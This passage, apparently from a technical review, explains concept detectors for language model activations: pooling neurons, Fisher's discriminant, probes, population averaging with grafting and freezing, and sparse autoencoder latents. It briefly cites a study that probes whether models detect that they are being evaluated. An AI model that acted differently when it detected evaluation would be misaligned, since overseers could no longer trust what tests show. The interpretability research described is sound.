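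Noise correlation depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose formal writing slightly raises the activations of all 100 neurons in a cheese detector. In a dataset of only recipes, formality hardly varies, so the neurons look almost independent. In ordinary web text, formality varies a lot, so the neurons rise and fall together and the detector separates the classes less well than it did on the recipes.

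A researcher can measure how much correlation between neurons hurts a plain average by randomly shuffling each neuron's readings, separately, among examples with the same label. This keeps each neuron's average and spread for each label but removes the correlation between neurons within a label. If the plain average does much better on the shuffled data, correlation limits it on the real data.

Polysemantic neurons can be good candidates for pooling if their false alarms rarely coincide. This is why the sum of the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found worked well. Pooling a hundred neurons that all respond to formality would help less, even if each were a better detector alone, because they would tend to produce false alarms on the same text.

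### Choosing the weights

A plain average also fails when neurons respond in opposite directions. If 50 neurons rise by 0.5 for the concept and 50 fall by 0.5, the average does not change. This sign cancellation is a particular risk in the residual stream.

Giving the falling neurons negative weights restores the signal and can also reduce the noise, because any noise that raises all the neurons together cancels. Abbott and Dayan show that the variance of such a sign-alternating average is σ²(1 − ρ)/k. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1 for every pair, 100 neurons give a separation of about 5.3, slightly better than the 5.0 of independent neurons, and the separation keeps growing as neurons are added.

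With uniform correlation, then, the ceiling exists only when all the neurons shift by the same amount. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a 2022 study of the hippocampus, explains that, more generally, shared noise puts a ceiling on the information a large population can carry only if part of the noise lies along the signal direction and so looks like the signal. Some brain areas seem to have this kind of noise. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021) found that in mouse visual cortex, information about the direction of a moving stimulus grew more slowly than the number of neurons. The study predicted that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, would carry 95 per cent of the information.

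An example with two neurons shows how the best weights depend on the noise. Neuron A's activation rises by 1 when the concept is present, while neuron B does not respond to the concept. The noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two neurons' noise is 0.8.

| Score | Weight on A | Weight on B | Separation | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
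| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 4% |
| Difference in means | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Optimal discriminant | 1 | −0.8 | 1.67 | 25% |

The plain average is worse than neuron A alone, because including B halves the signal and adds noise. Difference in means weights each neuron by its shift, so it ignores B. The optimal discriminant uses B to estimate the noise in A. When B is high, A is probably too high as well, and subtracting 0.8 × B removes the part of A's noise that B predicts. The signal is still 1, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so the separation rises from 1 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the separation would be about 7.

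For any number of neurons, the optimal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ lists the shift of each neuron and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of every neuron's variance and every pair's covariance. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. No weighted sum separates two classes with the same covariance more widely, and if the readings are also normal, no other kind of score does better.

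The same mechanism works in large groups. Suppose that in a pool of 100 neurons with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, only 50 shift by 0.5 when the concept is present and the rest do not respond. The plain average of all 100 has a separation of 0.76. Difference in means uses only the 50 responsive neurons and reaches 1.46. The optimal discriminant also uses the other 50 to measure the shared noise, and reaches 2.74. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, its true positive rate is 66 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for difference in means. A search that keeps only neurons whose average activation changes greatly with the concept would discard the 50 unresponsive neurons and lose this improvement.

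If the noise has the same variance in every direction, Σ changes nothing and the two methods agree, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Otherwise they can differ greatly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the noise in any direction. This guarantee is weak for a real layer. If one coordinate of the residual stream has 20 times the standard deviation of another, κ is at least 400 and the guaranteed cosine is at most 0.0025, so the bound allows the two directions to be almost perpendicular.

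### A good detector is not always a good description

Neuron B has a large weight in the optimal detector but carries no information about the concept by itself, so the weights of such a detector don't necessarily show where the model represents the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes this argument about logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to avoid interference. Difference in means recovers the truth direction if the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements.

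The study tested this on LLaMA-2. It trained both kinds of probe on true and false statements about cities, then added or subtracted each probe's direction inside the model while the model judged whether Spanish translations were correct. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference in means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false, while logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19, even though the two probes detected truth in the same translations with very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap mostly disappeared, with scores of 0.58 and 0.89 for difference in means and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

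The Σ⁻¹ correction also assumes that new text has the same noise as the training text. If A and B become uncorrelated on new text, the score A − 0.8B has a separation of 0.78, which is worse than A alone. *The Geometry of Truth* therefore applied the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used plain difference in means elsewhere.

Plain difference in means captures everything that differs between the two sets of examples, not only the concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for six properties in large models, including whether the model detects that it is being evaluated. The six mean differences pointed in nearly the same direction, mostly because each included a signal that the prompt had been modified. Trained probes for the same properties were almost at right angles,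 with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B.

Those angles alone are weak evidence for the study's interpretation that the probes found separate properties, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The probes in Llama-4-Scout were also nearly perpendicular, although they were the least accurate in the study.

Another line of work changes how angles are measured. Under the ordinary definition, two concepts that vary independently can have overlapping directions. Bau describes a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch to make such directions perpendicular by adding an inverse covariance matrix to the definition. Park and colleagues compute the matrix from the model's unembedding, whereas Bau's group computes it from the model's activity on real inputs. The correction in Bau's version resembles the one in Fisher's discriminant.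 Rescaling the space so that the noise is equal in every direction, then taking the difference in means in the rescaled space, gives exactly the optimal detector.

### When there are too few examples

The formula for the optimal weights needs Σ, which researchers have to estimate. For 100 neurons the matrix has 5,050 separate entries, and for all 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA-3-8B's residual stream it has about 8.4 million. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* says that even with 90 neurons, a covariance matrix fitted to 10 repetitions of each stimulus would probably be poor.

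The errors matter because the detector uses the inverse of the matrix. With few examples, some combinations of neurons vary very little in the sample by chance. The inverse gives these combinations huge weights, as if they had almost no noise, but they are noisier on new text. If there are fewer examples than neurons, some combinations do not vary at all and the inverse does not exist.

For normal noise, estimating Σ from n examples reduces the separation to roughly √(1 − k/n) of its ideal value, even if the shifts are known exactly. In the pool of 100 neurons with 50 silent ones, the ideal separation of 2.74 falls to about 2.6 with 1,000 examples, 1.9 with 200 and 1.2 with 125. Difference in means does not use Σ, so with exact shifts it would reach 1.46 regardless of n. The optimal method is therefore better here only with more than about 140 examples. For the full residual stream, the threshold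 would be in the thousands.

Directions from real models show a similar loss of stability. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its labelled topics into halves, estimated a direction from each half and measured how well the two agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. For English text, read at the last token in a model labelled E2B, difference in means scored 0.86 and the weights of logistic probes scored 0.52. For Yoruba text in the same model, the scores were 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method found a repeatable direction. The probes used one fixed setting, and a different one might have narrowed the gap between the methods. A highly repeatable direction can also reflect a confound, such as the modified-prompt signal, instead of the concept.

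Most researchers compromise by adding a constant to every variance in the estimated matrix before inverting it. A small constant keeps the weights from becoming extremely large. A very large one makes all directions look equally noisy, so the method reduces to difference in means. Regularisation, the penalty on large weights in a logistic probe, has a similar effect, and the right amount depends on the number of labelled examples.

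### Half-spaces, subspaces and balls

So far every score has been a weighted sum, but a detector can also measure how much of a vector lies in a subspace, or how close the vector is to a typical example. With each kind of score, the detector accepts vectors from a region of a different shape.

| Rule for flagging a vector x | Region accepted |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum w·x is at least t | A half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary |
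| Share of squared length inside a subspace is at least t | A double cone around the subspace |
| Distance from an average μ is at most r | A ball centred on μ |

A half-space has no outer limit. If doubling a vector doubles its score, a detector can flag an unusually long vector that resembles none of the training examples because a small part of it lies along the detector's direction. An unbounded score makes sense when a larger score means more of the concept, but it can also produce false positives on unfamiliar text.

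The subspace rule projects a vector onto the subspace and divides the squared length of the projection by the squared length of the whole vector. It can handle a concept with several forms, such as athletes from different sports, without merging them into one direction. Doubling a vector doesn't change the ratio. Reversing it doesn't either, so a subspace that captures praise could also accept criticism if the two point in opposite directions.

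By chance alone, a random vector in d dimensions has an average share of k/d inside a k-dimensional subspace. With 64 of 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.6 per cent. The standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, so a threshold of 1 per cent would accept about 99 per cent of random vectors and a threshold of 5 per cent would accept practically none. Enlarging the subspace to 256 dimensions raises the average share to 6.25 per cent, and the 5 per cent threshold then accepts about 99 per cent of random vectors. A share is therefore meaningful only when compared with k/d, and a threshold chosen for one size of subspace cannot be reused for another.

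Real activations are far from random, so k/d usually understates the false positives. For example, if one outlier coordinate holds a third of every vector's squared length, any subspace that contains its axis captures at least that share of every token, and k/d is far too low. Subtracting the average activation and rescaling the coordinates reduces this error. The safest baseline is the share that the subspace captures on ordinary text without the concept.

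A ball is bounded on every side, so it excludes vectors that are extreme in any direction, including those with an unusually strong version of the concept. It also weights every direction equally, which can waste most of the information in a large population. In the earlier example of 100 independent neurons with σ = 1, each of which shifts by 0.5, tokens with the concept lie about 10 units from their own average because the small deviations of 100 neurons add up. Tokens without it lie about 11.2 units away, and both distances vary by about 0.7. At 1 per cent false positives, a ball catches only about 20 per cent of the concept's tokens, whereas the half-space from the plain average catches over 99 per cent.

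The result reverses if the classes differ in spread instead of average. Suppose the 100 neurons have the same average on all text, but a standard deviation of 1 on the concept and 2 on everything else. Difference in means cannot separate the classes, because their averages are the same. But text with the concept now lies at a distance of about 10 from that average and other text at about 20, so a ball centered on the average separates them almost perfectly. Population averaging uses a ball, so it should do well to the extent that the neurons it selects vary little on the concept and widely on other text.

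### Combining layers

Detectors can also combine activity from different layers of a model. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) read the residual stream at a text's last token after every layer, find a few useful directions in each layer and combine the results. The team later published its findings in *Science*, MIT News reported.

An algorithm called a recursive feature machine finds the directions. It starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new vector from its similarity to each training example, where similarity falls with distance. This predictor can learn curved boundaries. The algorithm then calculates the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at each training example and combines these directions into a matrix. It uses the matrix to redefine distance, so that differences along influential directions count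 for more, and fits the predictor again. After eight rounds (three for a task with six categories), the leading eigenvectors of the matrix, the directions that influence the prediction most, become the concept directions for that layer.

The detector keeps between one and six directions per layer, depending on the task. With 32 layers and two directions in each, it reduces every text to 64 numbers. A final predictor, either a linear regression or another recursive feature machine, learns to combine them. It trains on separate validation examples, which should keep it from relying on a layer that overfits its training data. If the final predictor is linear, the finished detector is still a weighted sum of activations, but across the whole model, and the nonlinear part only chooses the directions.

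Beaglehole and colleagues tested the method on seven detection tasks from six datasets, two of them from HaluEval. The table gives the best F1 from any single layer and from any combination of layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Single layer | Combined layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers to questions | 0.927 | 0.939 | +0.012 |
| HaluEval, hallucinations in general responses | 0.669 | 0.721 | +0.052 |
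| FAVA, hallucinations in text | 0.614 | 0.652 | +0.038 |
| HaluEval-Wild, types of query likely to cause hallucination | 0.674 | 0.650 | −0.024 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.814 | 0.815 | +0.001 |
| ToxicChat, toxic content | 0.648 | 0.729 | +0.081 |
| TruthGen, untruthful statements | 0.887 | 0.890 | +0.003 |

Combining layers helps by about 0.02 on average, with the largest gain on toxic content. It also helps on general hallucinations, even though the directions for that task came from question-answering data and the detector had to transfer to different text. The differences on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, and each HaluEval-Wild test used only 50 examples. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the best combination was slightly worse than the best single layer on AgentHarm and TruthGen, but 0.020 better on ToxicChat.

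The nonlinear search for directions also contributes less than readers might expect from the method's name. Linear regression at both stages came within 0.01 of the best combined score on three of the seven tasks, and within about 0.04 on all seven.

We would expect modest gains from the pooling formula. Because layers only add to the residual stream, readings from neighbouring layers share much of their signal and noise. Thirty-two layers are therefore equivalent to far fewer than 32 independent detectors.

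## Population averaging, step by step

Population averaging builds a detector from a few labelled examples. To detect the word "cheese" in one layer of a model, a researcher averages the activation vectors at every "cheese" in a training text, keeps the subpopulation of neurons that stayed near their average each time, and sets a radius based on how far the examples strayed from the mean. The detector flags any new token whose activity falls within that radius of the mean. Wu and colleagues call the mean, subpopulation and radius together a chunk, psychologists' term for items that people perceive as a single unit, such as the letters of a familiar word.

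### The reflection hypothesis

The method can only work if a concept produces similar activity each time it occurs. Wu and colleagues expect this because of their reflection hypothesis, that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. They first tested the hypothesis on small recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a vector, called the hidden state, as memory.

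The training sequences contained the pattern ABCD, first repeated without a break, then scattered among Es, then scattered among random Es, Fs and Gs. In all three cases, the hidden state went through a recognisable series of values whenever ABCD appeared. The researchers grouped each neuron's readings into clusters and replaced each reading with its cluster's number, so every hidden state became a string of digits. A look-up table from these strings to the input symbols made no mistakes on the test set. This technique, discrete sequence chunking, suits networks with few neurons. Population averaging adapts it to large models, where clustering every neuron would take too much computation.

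Some of this is unsurprising, because a network computes its activity from its input, so a repeated input tends to produce repeated activity even in an untrained network. Comparing trained and untrained networks is more informative. Wu and colleagues did this using sequences containing the words AB, ABCD and CDAB among Es. After CD comes E if the word is ABCD but A if the word is CDAB, so a good predictor has to treat the two CDs differently. The trained network's activity contained a wider variety of chunks than the untrained network's, which suggests that training had created extra states for different contexts. In a related experiment, networks trained on vocabularies with more levels of nesting, where longer words combine shorter ones, also had more chunks.

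These results support the reflection hypothesis, but the extra states are a problem for population averaging. If a network represents the same symbol differently in different contexts, a single average may not describe any of those representations well.

### From examples to a detector

The first step is to calculate each neuron's mean over the labelled occurrences. A neuron then joins the subpopulation if, on every one of those occurrences,

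|reading − mean| ≤ tolerance

The distance between the chunk and any activation vector depends only on these neurons:

distance = (sum of (reading − mean)² over the subpopulation) / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the whole layer, or 4,096 in LLaMA-3-8B. The radius Δ is the largest distance among the training occurrences, and the detector flags a new vector if its distance is at most Δ. (Strictly, Δ is a squared distance divided by d. The ball's radius in the ordinary sense is √(dΔ).)

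Wu and colleagues justify using the mean by citing the strong law of large numbers, which guarantees that the mean converges. But the mean also converges for neurons unrelated to the concept, and convergence doesn't imply that individual occurrences lie close to the mean. Only the tolerance check tests whether they do.

The tolerance is the one setting left to choose. The researchers try 40 values, 2 × 0.8^i for i from 0 to 39, which run from 2 down to about 0.0003. They keep the value that gives the best combination of true and false positive rates on the training text.

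Suppose a layer has four neurons and "cheese" occurs three times in the training text.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Third "cheese" | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Largest deviation | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A tolerance of 0.2 keeps neurons 1, 2 and 4 and excludes neuron 3. For the three occurrences, the squared deviations over the remaining neurons add up to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing by 4 gives distances of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0025, so Δ is 0.005.

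The word "milk" has the activation vector (1.0, 0.2, 5.0, −0.5). Neuron 1 is 0.1 below its mean and neurons 2 and 4 match theirs, so the distance is 0.0025 and the detector flags the word, a false positive. A new instance of "cheese" has the vector (1.3, 0.2, 2.0, −0.5). Neuron 1 is 0.2 above its mean, so the distance is 0.04/4 = 0.01, twice the radius, and the detector misses it.

A looser tolerance would have prevented both errors. The 40 tolerances produce just three different detectors in this example, because the detector changes only when the tolerance passes some neuron's largest deviation.

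| Tolerances | Neurons kept | Δ | "Milk" | New "cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1.02 (4 values) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.255 | Rejected | Flagged |
| 0.82 to 0.11 (10 values) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.005 | Flagged | Missed |
| 0.088 to 0.0003 (26 values) | 2 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |

Neuron 3 varies a lot on "cheese", but it is even further from its mean on "milk", and no other neuron can separate the two words. If "milk" occurs in the training text, the search will choose one of the loosest tolerances because they give no false positives. If it doesn't, those tolerances may have no advantage.

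### What follows from the rules

Every training occurrence is inside the ball, because Δ is the distance of the furthest one. The true positive rate on the training text is therefore 100 per cent at all 40 tolerances, for every concept and layer. The search can only reduce false positives, although it is meant to balance them against true positives. Missed detections appear only on new text, where occurrences will tend to lie further from the mean than the training occurrences, which helped to set it.

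Tightening the tolerance can remove neurons but never add them. Removing neurons can never increase Δ, but it also brings other tokens closer, because their distances have fewer terms. The false positive rate can therefore rise or fall, as it does in the example, so it makes sense to try many tolerances.

The rule for keeping neurons uses only tokens with the concept, so it selects neurons whose values are steady across those tokens. But a detector also needs values that differ between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. In the example, neuron 2 has the value 0.2 on every token, so the rule keeps it at every tolerance. A constant neuron does no harm among useful ones, since it adds zero to every distance, but on its own it gives a detector that flags every token. The search would normally reject such a detector for its 100 per cent false positive rate. Even so, constant neurons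 can make a chunk look much larger than the part of it that detects the concept.

The tolerance is also the same for every neuron, although some coordinates of the residual stream are many times larger than others. A neuron that never leaves the range from −0.05 to 0.05 passes a tolerance of 0.2 for every concept. An outlier coordinate that varies by 10 can never pass, even if it would identify the concept well. One remedy would be to divide each neuron's spread on the concept by its spread on ordinary text and keep the neurons with the smallest ratios. This would exclude both the constant neuron and neurons that vary little only because their values are always small.

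When a neuron is dropped, the detector also accepts any value for it. The accepted region is a ball in the remaining neurons but has no limit in the dropped ones. In the example, "milk" would still count as "cheese" if neuron 3's activity were 500 instead of 5. Population averaging therefore protects less against unfamiliar activity than a ball over the whole layer would.

Dividing by d does not affect any decision, because it scales both sides of the comparison equally, but it does make radii hard to interpret. Suppose two chunks in LLaMA-3-8B have 40 and 4,000 neurons, and the average squared deviation per neuron is 0.01 at the furthest training occurrence of each. Δ is then about 0.0001 for the first and 0.01 for the second, although their neurons are equally steady. Since a smaller Δ may only mean that fewer neurons survived, radii are not a fair way to compare how consistently a model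 represents different words, or the same word in different layers.

The number of surviving neurons also depends on the amount of data. If a neuron's readings on a concept are normally distributed and the tolerance is two standard deviations, the neuron has roughly a two in three chance of passing with 10 occurrences but only about one in ten with 50. A researcher who collects more examples, or more varied ones, therefore tends to find a smaller subpopulation at the same tolerance, even though the model hasn't changed.

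### Detecting words

Wu and colleagues ran their main language model test on LLaMA-3-8B, using the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". They labelled the last token of each word, because the tokenizer can split the same word in different ways, and built a separate detector for each layer. They plot the results by layer and describe the true positive rate as high and the false positive rate as low throughout. They also report that the chunks detected these words better than the best SAE latents.

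The test is harder than it might have been because "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" are likely to appear in similar sentences, and "cheesecake" contains the other two words. A detector that had learned only the topic of food would confuse them. Measuring activity at the last token matters here too. If the tokenizer splits "cheesecake" into "cheese" and "cake", LLaMA's activity at the first piece is the same as for the word "cheese" in the same sentence, so no detector could tell the two words apart until the model has processed the rest.

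In other respects the test was easy. It used one training passage and one test passage, both on the same subject. A low false positive rate on the test passage shows that the detector can reject other words in that kind of text, but is little evidence of how it would perform on computer code, legal contracts or a novel. The length of a passage also limits the number of examples. If a word occurs ten times in the test passage, each miss lowers the true positive rate by 10 percentage points.

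The model also processed each sentence separately, from its first token up to the current one, so the activity at "cheese" could reflect the earlier words of the sentence but not the paragraphs before it. This probably made the activity steadier than it would be in the middle of a long document.

Layer 0 detects words perfectly, but this result is trivial because the vector there is just the token's embedding. If a word always ends in the same token, its vector is identical every time, so every neuron's deviation is zero and Δ is zero. The detector then accepts only exact copies of that embedding, which amounts to searching the text for the token.

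Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, an earlier preprint on the same method, that earlier layers were more reliable than later ones. They suggest that later layers do extra processing to distinguish contexts, so the same word produces more varied activity there. This is plausible, and it means that the detector works best where the model has processed the text least. Because layers only add to the residual stream, some trace of the token's identity can persist to the last layer, and a detector in layer 20 may be picking up mostly that trace.

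This limits what any test on single words can show. The label is a spelling, which a text search finds without error, and layer 0 already matches that search. Good results in deeper layers show that activity at a word stays recognisable as the model processes it, but not that the chunk represents the idea of cheese. To show that, the detector would have to respond to "cheddar" or the French word "fromage", or distinguish cheese as food from "say cheese".

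### A hundred words and four architectures

Wu and colleagues extended the test to the 100 most frequent words in English and to three more models: T5-small, RWKV (169 million parameters) and Mamba (130 million parameters). T5-small uses an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. RWKV, a large recurrent network, and Mamba, a state-space model, both pass a compressed memory from one token to the next. The researchers conclude that the method reliably detects words in all of these designs.

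The range of architectures is a strength because it shows that the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of LLaMA. But all four models begin by looking up an embedding for each token, which gives an easy way to detect words. RWKV and Mamba were also roughly 50 to 60 times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B.

The summary chart for the 100 words shows averages with error bars for the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely the average is known. For 100 words, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation between words. An error bar of 2 percentage points would therefore mean a standard deviation of 20 points, so some words could do badly even when the error bars are small.

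Prepositions are among the words with weaker results. The most frequent English words are mostly function words such as "the", "of" and "in", whose contribution to a sentence depends heavily on the words around them. For example, a neuron might have a value of 1 at "in" when the context suggests a place will follow ("she lives in") and −1 when it suggests a date ("he was born in"). Its mean would be 0. A tolerance below 1 would discard the neuron, although it responds very consistently within each context. A tolerance above 1 would keep it, but the ball, centred on 0, would cover both groups and also the values between them, which "in" never produces.

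Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if a network has several chunks for one concept, averaging them can make the concept harder to identify, which they say may limit the method in highly dynamic contexts. A researcher who knows the contexts can label them separately and build one chunk for each. But this leaves fewer examples per chunk, and often nobody knows in advance which contexts the model distinguishes.

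### Traces of the previous word and the next one

A token's embedding contains no information about its neighbours, so detecting a neighbouring word is a better test of what the model has computed. Wu and colleagues therefore moved the labels to nearby tokens. In the sentence "She put the cheese on the table", a detector for the memory of "cheese" trains on the activity at "on", one token later, and a detector for the prediction of "cheese" trains on the activity at "the", one token earlier. They also did this for the 100 frequent words, with shifts of up to two tokens.

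The later version of the paper reports that the method reliably detected both memory and prediction. The preprint adds that information about context appeared in the later layers, as expected, since the embedding layer has none. The model's activity also formed three distinct patterns for "cheese" as a memory, as the current word and as a prediction. The subpopulation for remembering a word was much sparser than the one for the current word, and the one for predicting a word was the smallest.

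Wu and colleagues take these sizes to mean that fewer neurons are responsible for predicting a word than for encoding one. The selection rule alone could produce the same pattern. At the word "cheese", nearly all the training examples share a token, so many neurons have similar readings across examples. One position later, the token may be "on", "is" or a comma, so far fewer neurons will stay within the tolerance on every example. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could pick random positions with an equally varied mix of tokens and count how many neurons pass the selection rule there.

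A detector can predict the next word only as well as the preceding text allows, and many words could follow "She put the". Very good results would therefore suggest that the passages are repetitive. If "cheese" usually follows "cream" in both the training and the test passage, a detector for "cream" would appear to predict "cheese" almost perfectly. The T5 results need a further check because T5's encoder reads the text in both directions, so a trace of the next word in the encoder's activity would come from reading that word, not predicting it.

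### Story schemas

The most ambitious test moved from words to a schema, a standard sequence of events that many stories share. In this schema, the narrator goes somewhere that sells food, buys something, takes it somewhere to eat, eats it and reacts. In Wu and colleagues' example, someone buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. In one control story, the narrator bites into a burrito from home, then walks into the office and greets everyone. In another, the narrator microwaves leftovers, eats on the couch and looks at a phone.

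Wu and colleagues built the chunk from activity at the ends of sentences in 20 stories that followed the schema, and used 13 control stories to measure false positives. They then tested it on 18 new stories with the schema and 15 new controls. The chunk was active at the ends of sentences in the stories with the schema but not in the controls. They conclude that population averaging can capture abstract narrative structure.

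This is more interesting than detecting "cheese", because the token at the end of a sentence is usually a full stop whatever the story is about. That token's embedding doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have moved the relevant information to that position from earlier in the story.

However, the information might not be the schema itself. The stories that follow the schema mention shops and purchases, while the quoted controls take place at home or at work and involve no purchase, so a detector that responds to buying food would separate them without representing the order of events. The quoted schema stories also end with a smile or with the narrator loving a drink, while the controls end with a greeting or a phone, so activity at the final full stop could reflect the happy reaction alone. Better controls would use the same events in the wrong order, so that the narrator smiles,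 eats the muffin, walks to the park and only then goes to the bakery to buy it.

The test set is also small. A detector that flagged every story would be right on 18 of 33, or 55 per cent. Even a detector that flagged all 18 schema stories and rejected all 15 controls could have a true miss rate as high as about 15 per cent and a true false positive rate as high as about 18 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent limits). The result is encouraging for a first attempt, and a few hundred stories with reordered controls would make it much stronger.

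### Grafting and freezing

Wu and colleagues changed the neurons' activity to test whether the model uses the information in a chunk. Grafting, applied at a chosen token, sets the neurons in a chunk's subpopulation to their mean values for the concept. Freezing sets them to zero. Both leave the other neurons unchanged, and the model continues writing from the altered activity.

Grafting's effect is clearest in the RNN experiments. A network had read E and then A, so it was about to predict B. The researchers replaced its hidden state with the one it normally has after B and gave it C as the next input. It predicted D, as if it had been in the middle of the sequence ABCD. Other combinations of states and inputs changed the prediction in the same regular way.

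They also used grafting to help a network learn. Two identical RNNs learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then trained on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins parts of two old ones. In only one of the networks, the researchers replaced the hidden state at each D with the state for having read J and then K, which leads to a prediction of L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other. The result shows that the network could reuse an old state in a new word, though the improvement is hardly surprising because the graft supplied the missing step from D to L.

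In LLaMA-3, grafting changed the subject of the text. The conference slides include samples for the prompt "Hello, how are you doing?" Without a graft, the model wrote as a young law student who loves art and literature. With the "cake" chunk, it wrote about how sweet cakes are, and with the "cheese" chunk, it wrote that it was talking about cheese. Wu and colleagues report that this works for many concepts and types of question, based on a sample of 100. To test freezing, they chose prompts that normally lead the model to use a particular word, and found that freezing that word's chunk can make the model avoid it.

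In a summary on their laboratory's website, Wu and colleagues treat the effect of grafting as evidence that chunks influence the model's computation and are more than correlations. The samples support a limited version of this claim. The mean values for "cheese" contain information that later layers can use, and putting those values into the model makes it write about cheese.

It is less clear that the effect depends on which neurons were selected. If a subpopulation includes most of a layer, grafting replaces nearly the whole activation vector with an average "cheese" vector, which should have an effect similar to adding the word to the prompt. Almost any large set of neurons might then work. One useful control would graft the "cheese" means into a random set of the same size, and another would graft them only into the neurons the tolerance rule discarded. If these worked just as well, selecting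 for steadiness would have added nothing.

The four-neuron example shows how the discarded neurons could matter. Grafting the "cheese" chunk (with a tolerance of 0.2) onto "milk" changes the vector only slightly, from (1.0, 0.2, 5.0, −0.5) to (1.1, 0.2, 5.0, −0.5). Neuron 3, the only one that clearly separates the two words, stays at 5.0, so a model that relied on it would still treat the token as "milk".

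Freezing is harder to interpret, because zero is not a neutral value for most neurons. Neuron 2 has a value of 0.2 on every word in the example, so setting it to zero removes nothing specific to cheese but may still disrupt the model. If thousands of neurons are changed, the model may stop producing the word "cheese" only because its writing has become worse in general. Measuring its predictions on unrelated text would reveal this damage, as Haider and colleagues did when they erased bands of activity. Replacing each neuron's value with its average over ordinary text, as Arora and colleagues did with neurons outside their circuits, would remove the concept with less disruption than setting the value to zero.

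## Sparse autoencoder features as concept detectors

Population averaging requires labels from the start to show where a concept occurs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents from unlabelled text, and researchers need labels only afterwards, to find the latent that matches a concept and check how well it detects that concept. One SAE can therefore supply candidate detectors for thousands of concepts, although its training did not target any of them.

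### From a latent to a detector

An SAE first gives each latent a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation vector x plus a constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The two best-known designs turn these scores into activities in different ways:

ReLU: aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0)

Top-K: aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0) if zᵢ is among the K largest scores, otherwise 0

A ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of its latents' activities, which keeps most latents at zero. A Top-K SAE needs no such penalty. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU in which a latent is active only if its score exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

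In a Top-K SAE, whether a latent is active depends on how its score ranks against the scores of the other latents. Suppose K is 2 and there are three latents. On one token their scores are 5, 3 and 2, so the third latent is inactive. On another token their scores are 1, 0.5 and 2, so the third latent is active even though its score hasn't changed.

A ReLU latent does not compete with other latents. Its activation exceeds a threshold t exactly when w · x > t − b, so it accepts a half-space, as a linear probe does. With enough labelled examples, a probe trained on the same vectors should do at least as well. The SAE may do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, because it narrows an infinite choice of directions to a list of plausible ones.

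There are two common ways to pick a latent from that list. In the first, a language model writes a short description of each latent based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and the researcher picks the latent whose description fits the concept. This has the same weakness as judging any unit by its strongest activations. The second way is to run labelled examples through the SAE and keep the latent that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. The benchmark *MAxBench* (2026) tries nine thresholds for every latent and ranks the latents by their best Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well yes-or-no decisions agree with the labels. It then combines several latents for each concept.

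The last step is to set a threshold. The simplest choice is zero, which flags every token on which the latent is active. A higher threshold chosen on training text often removes weak activations unrelated to the concept.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent can match its description on every example a researcher looks at and still miss many cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a concept with exact labels, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", recorded the residual stream at the word (here, "tartan"), and looked for latents in Gemma Scope that tracked each letter.

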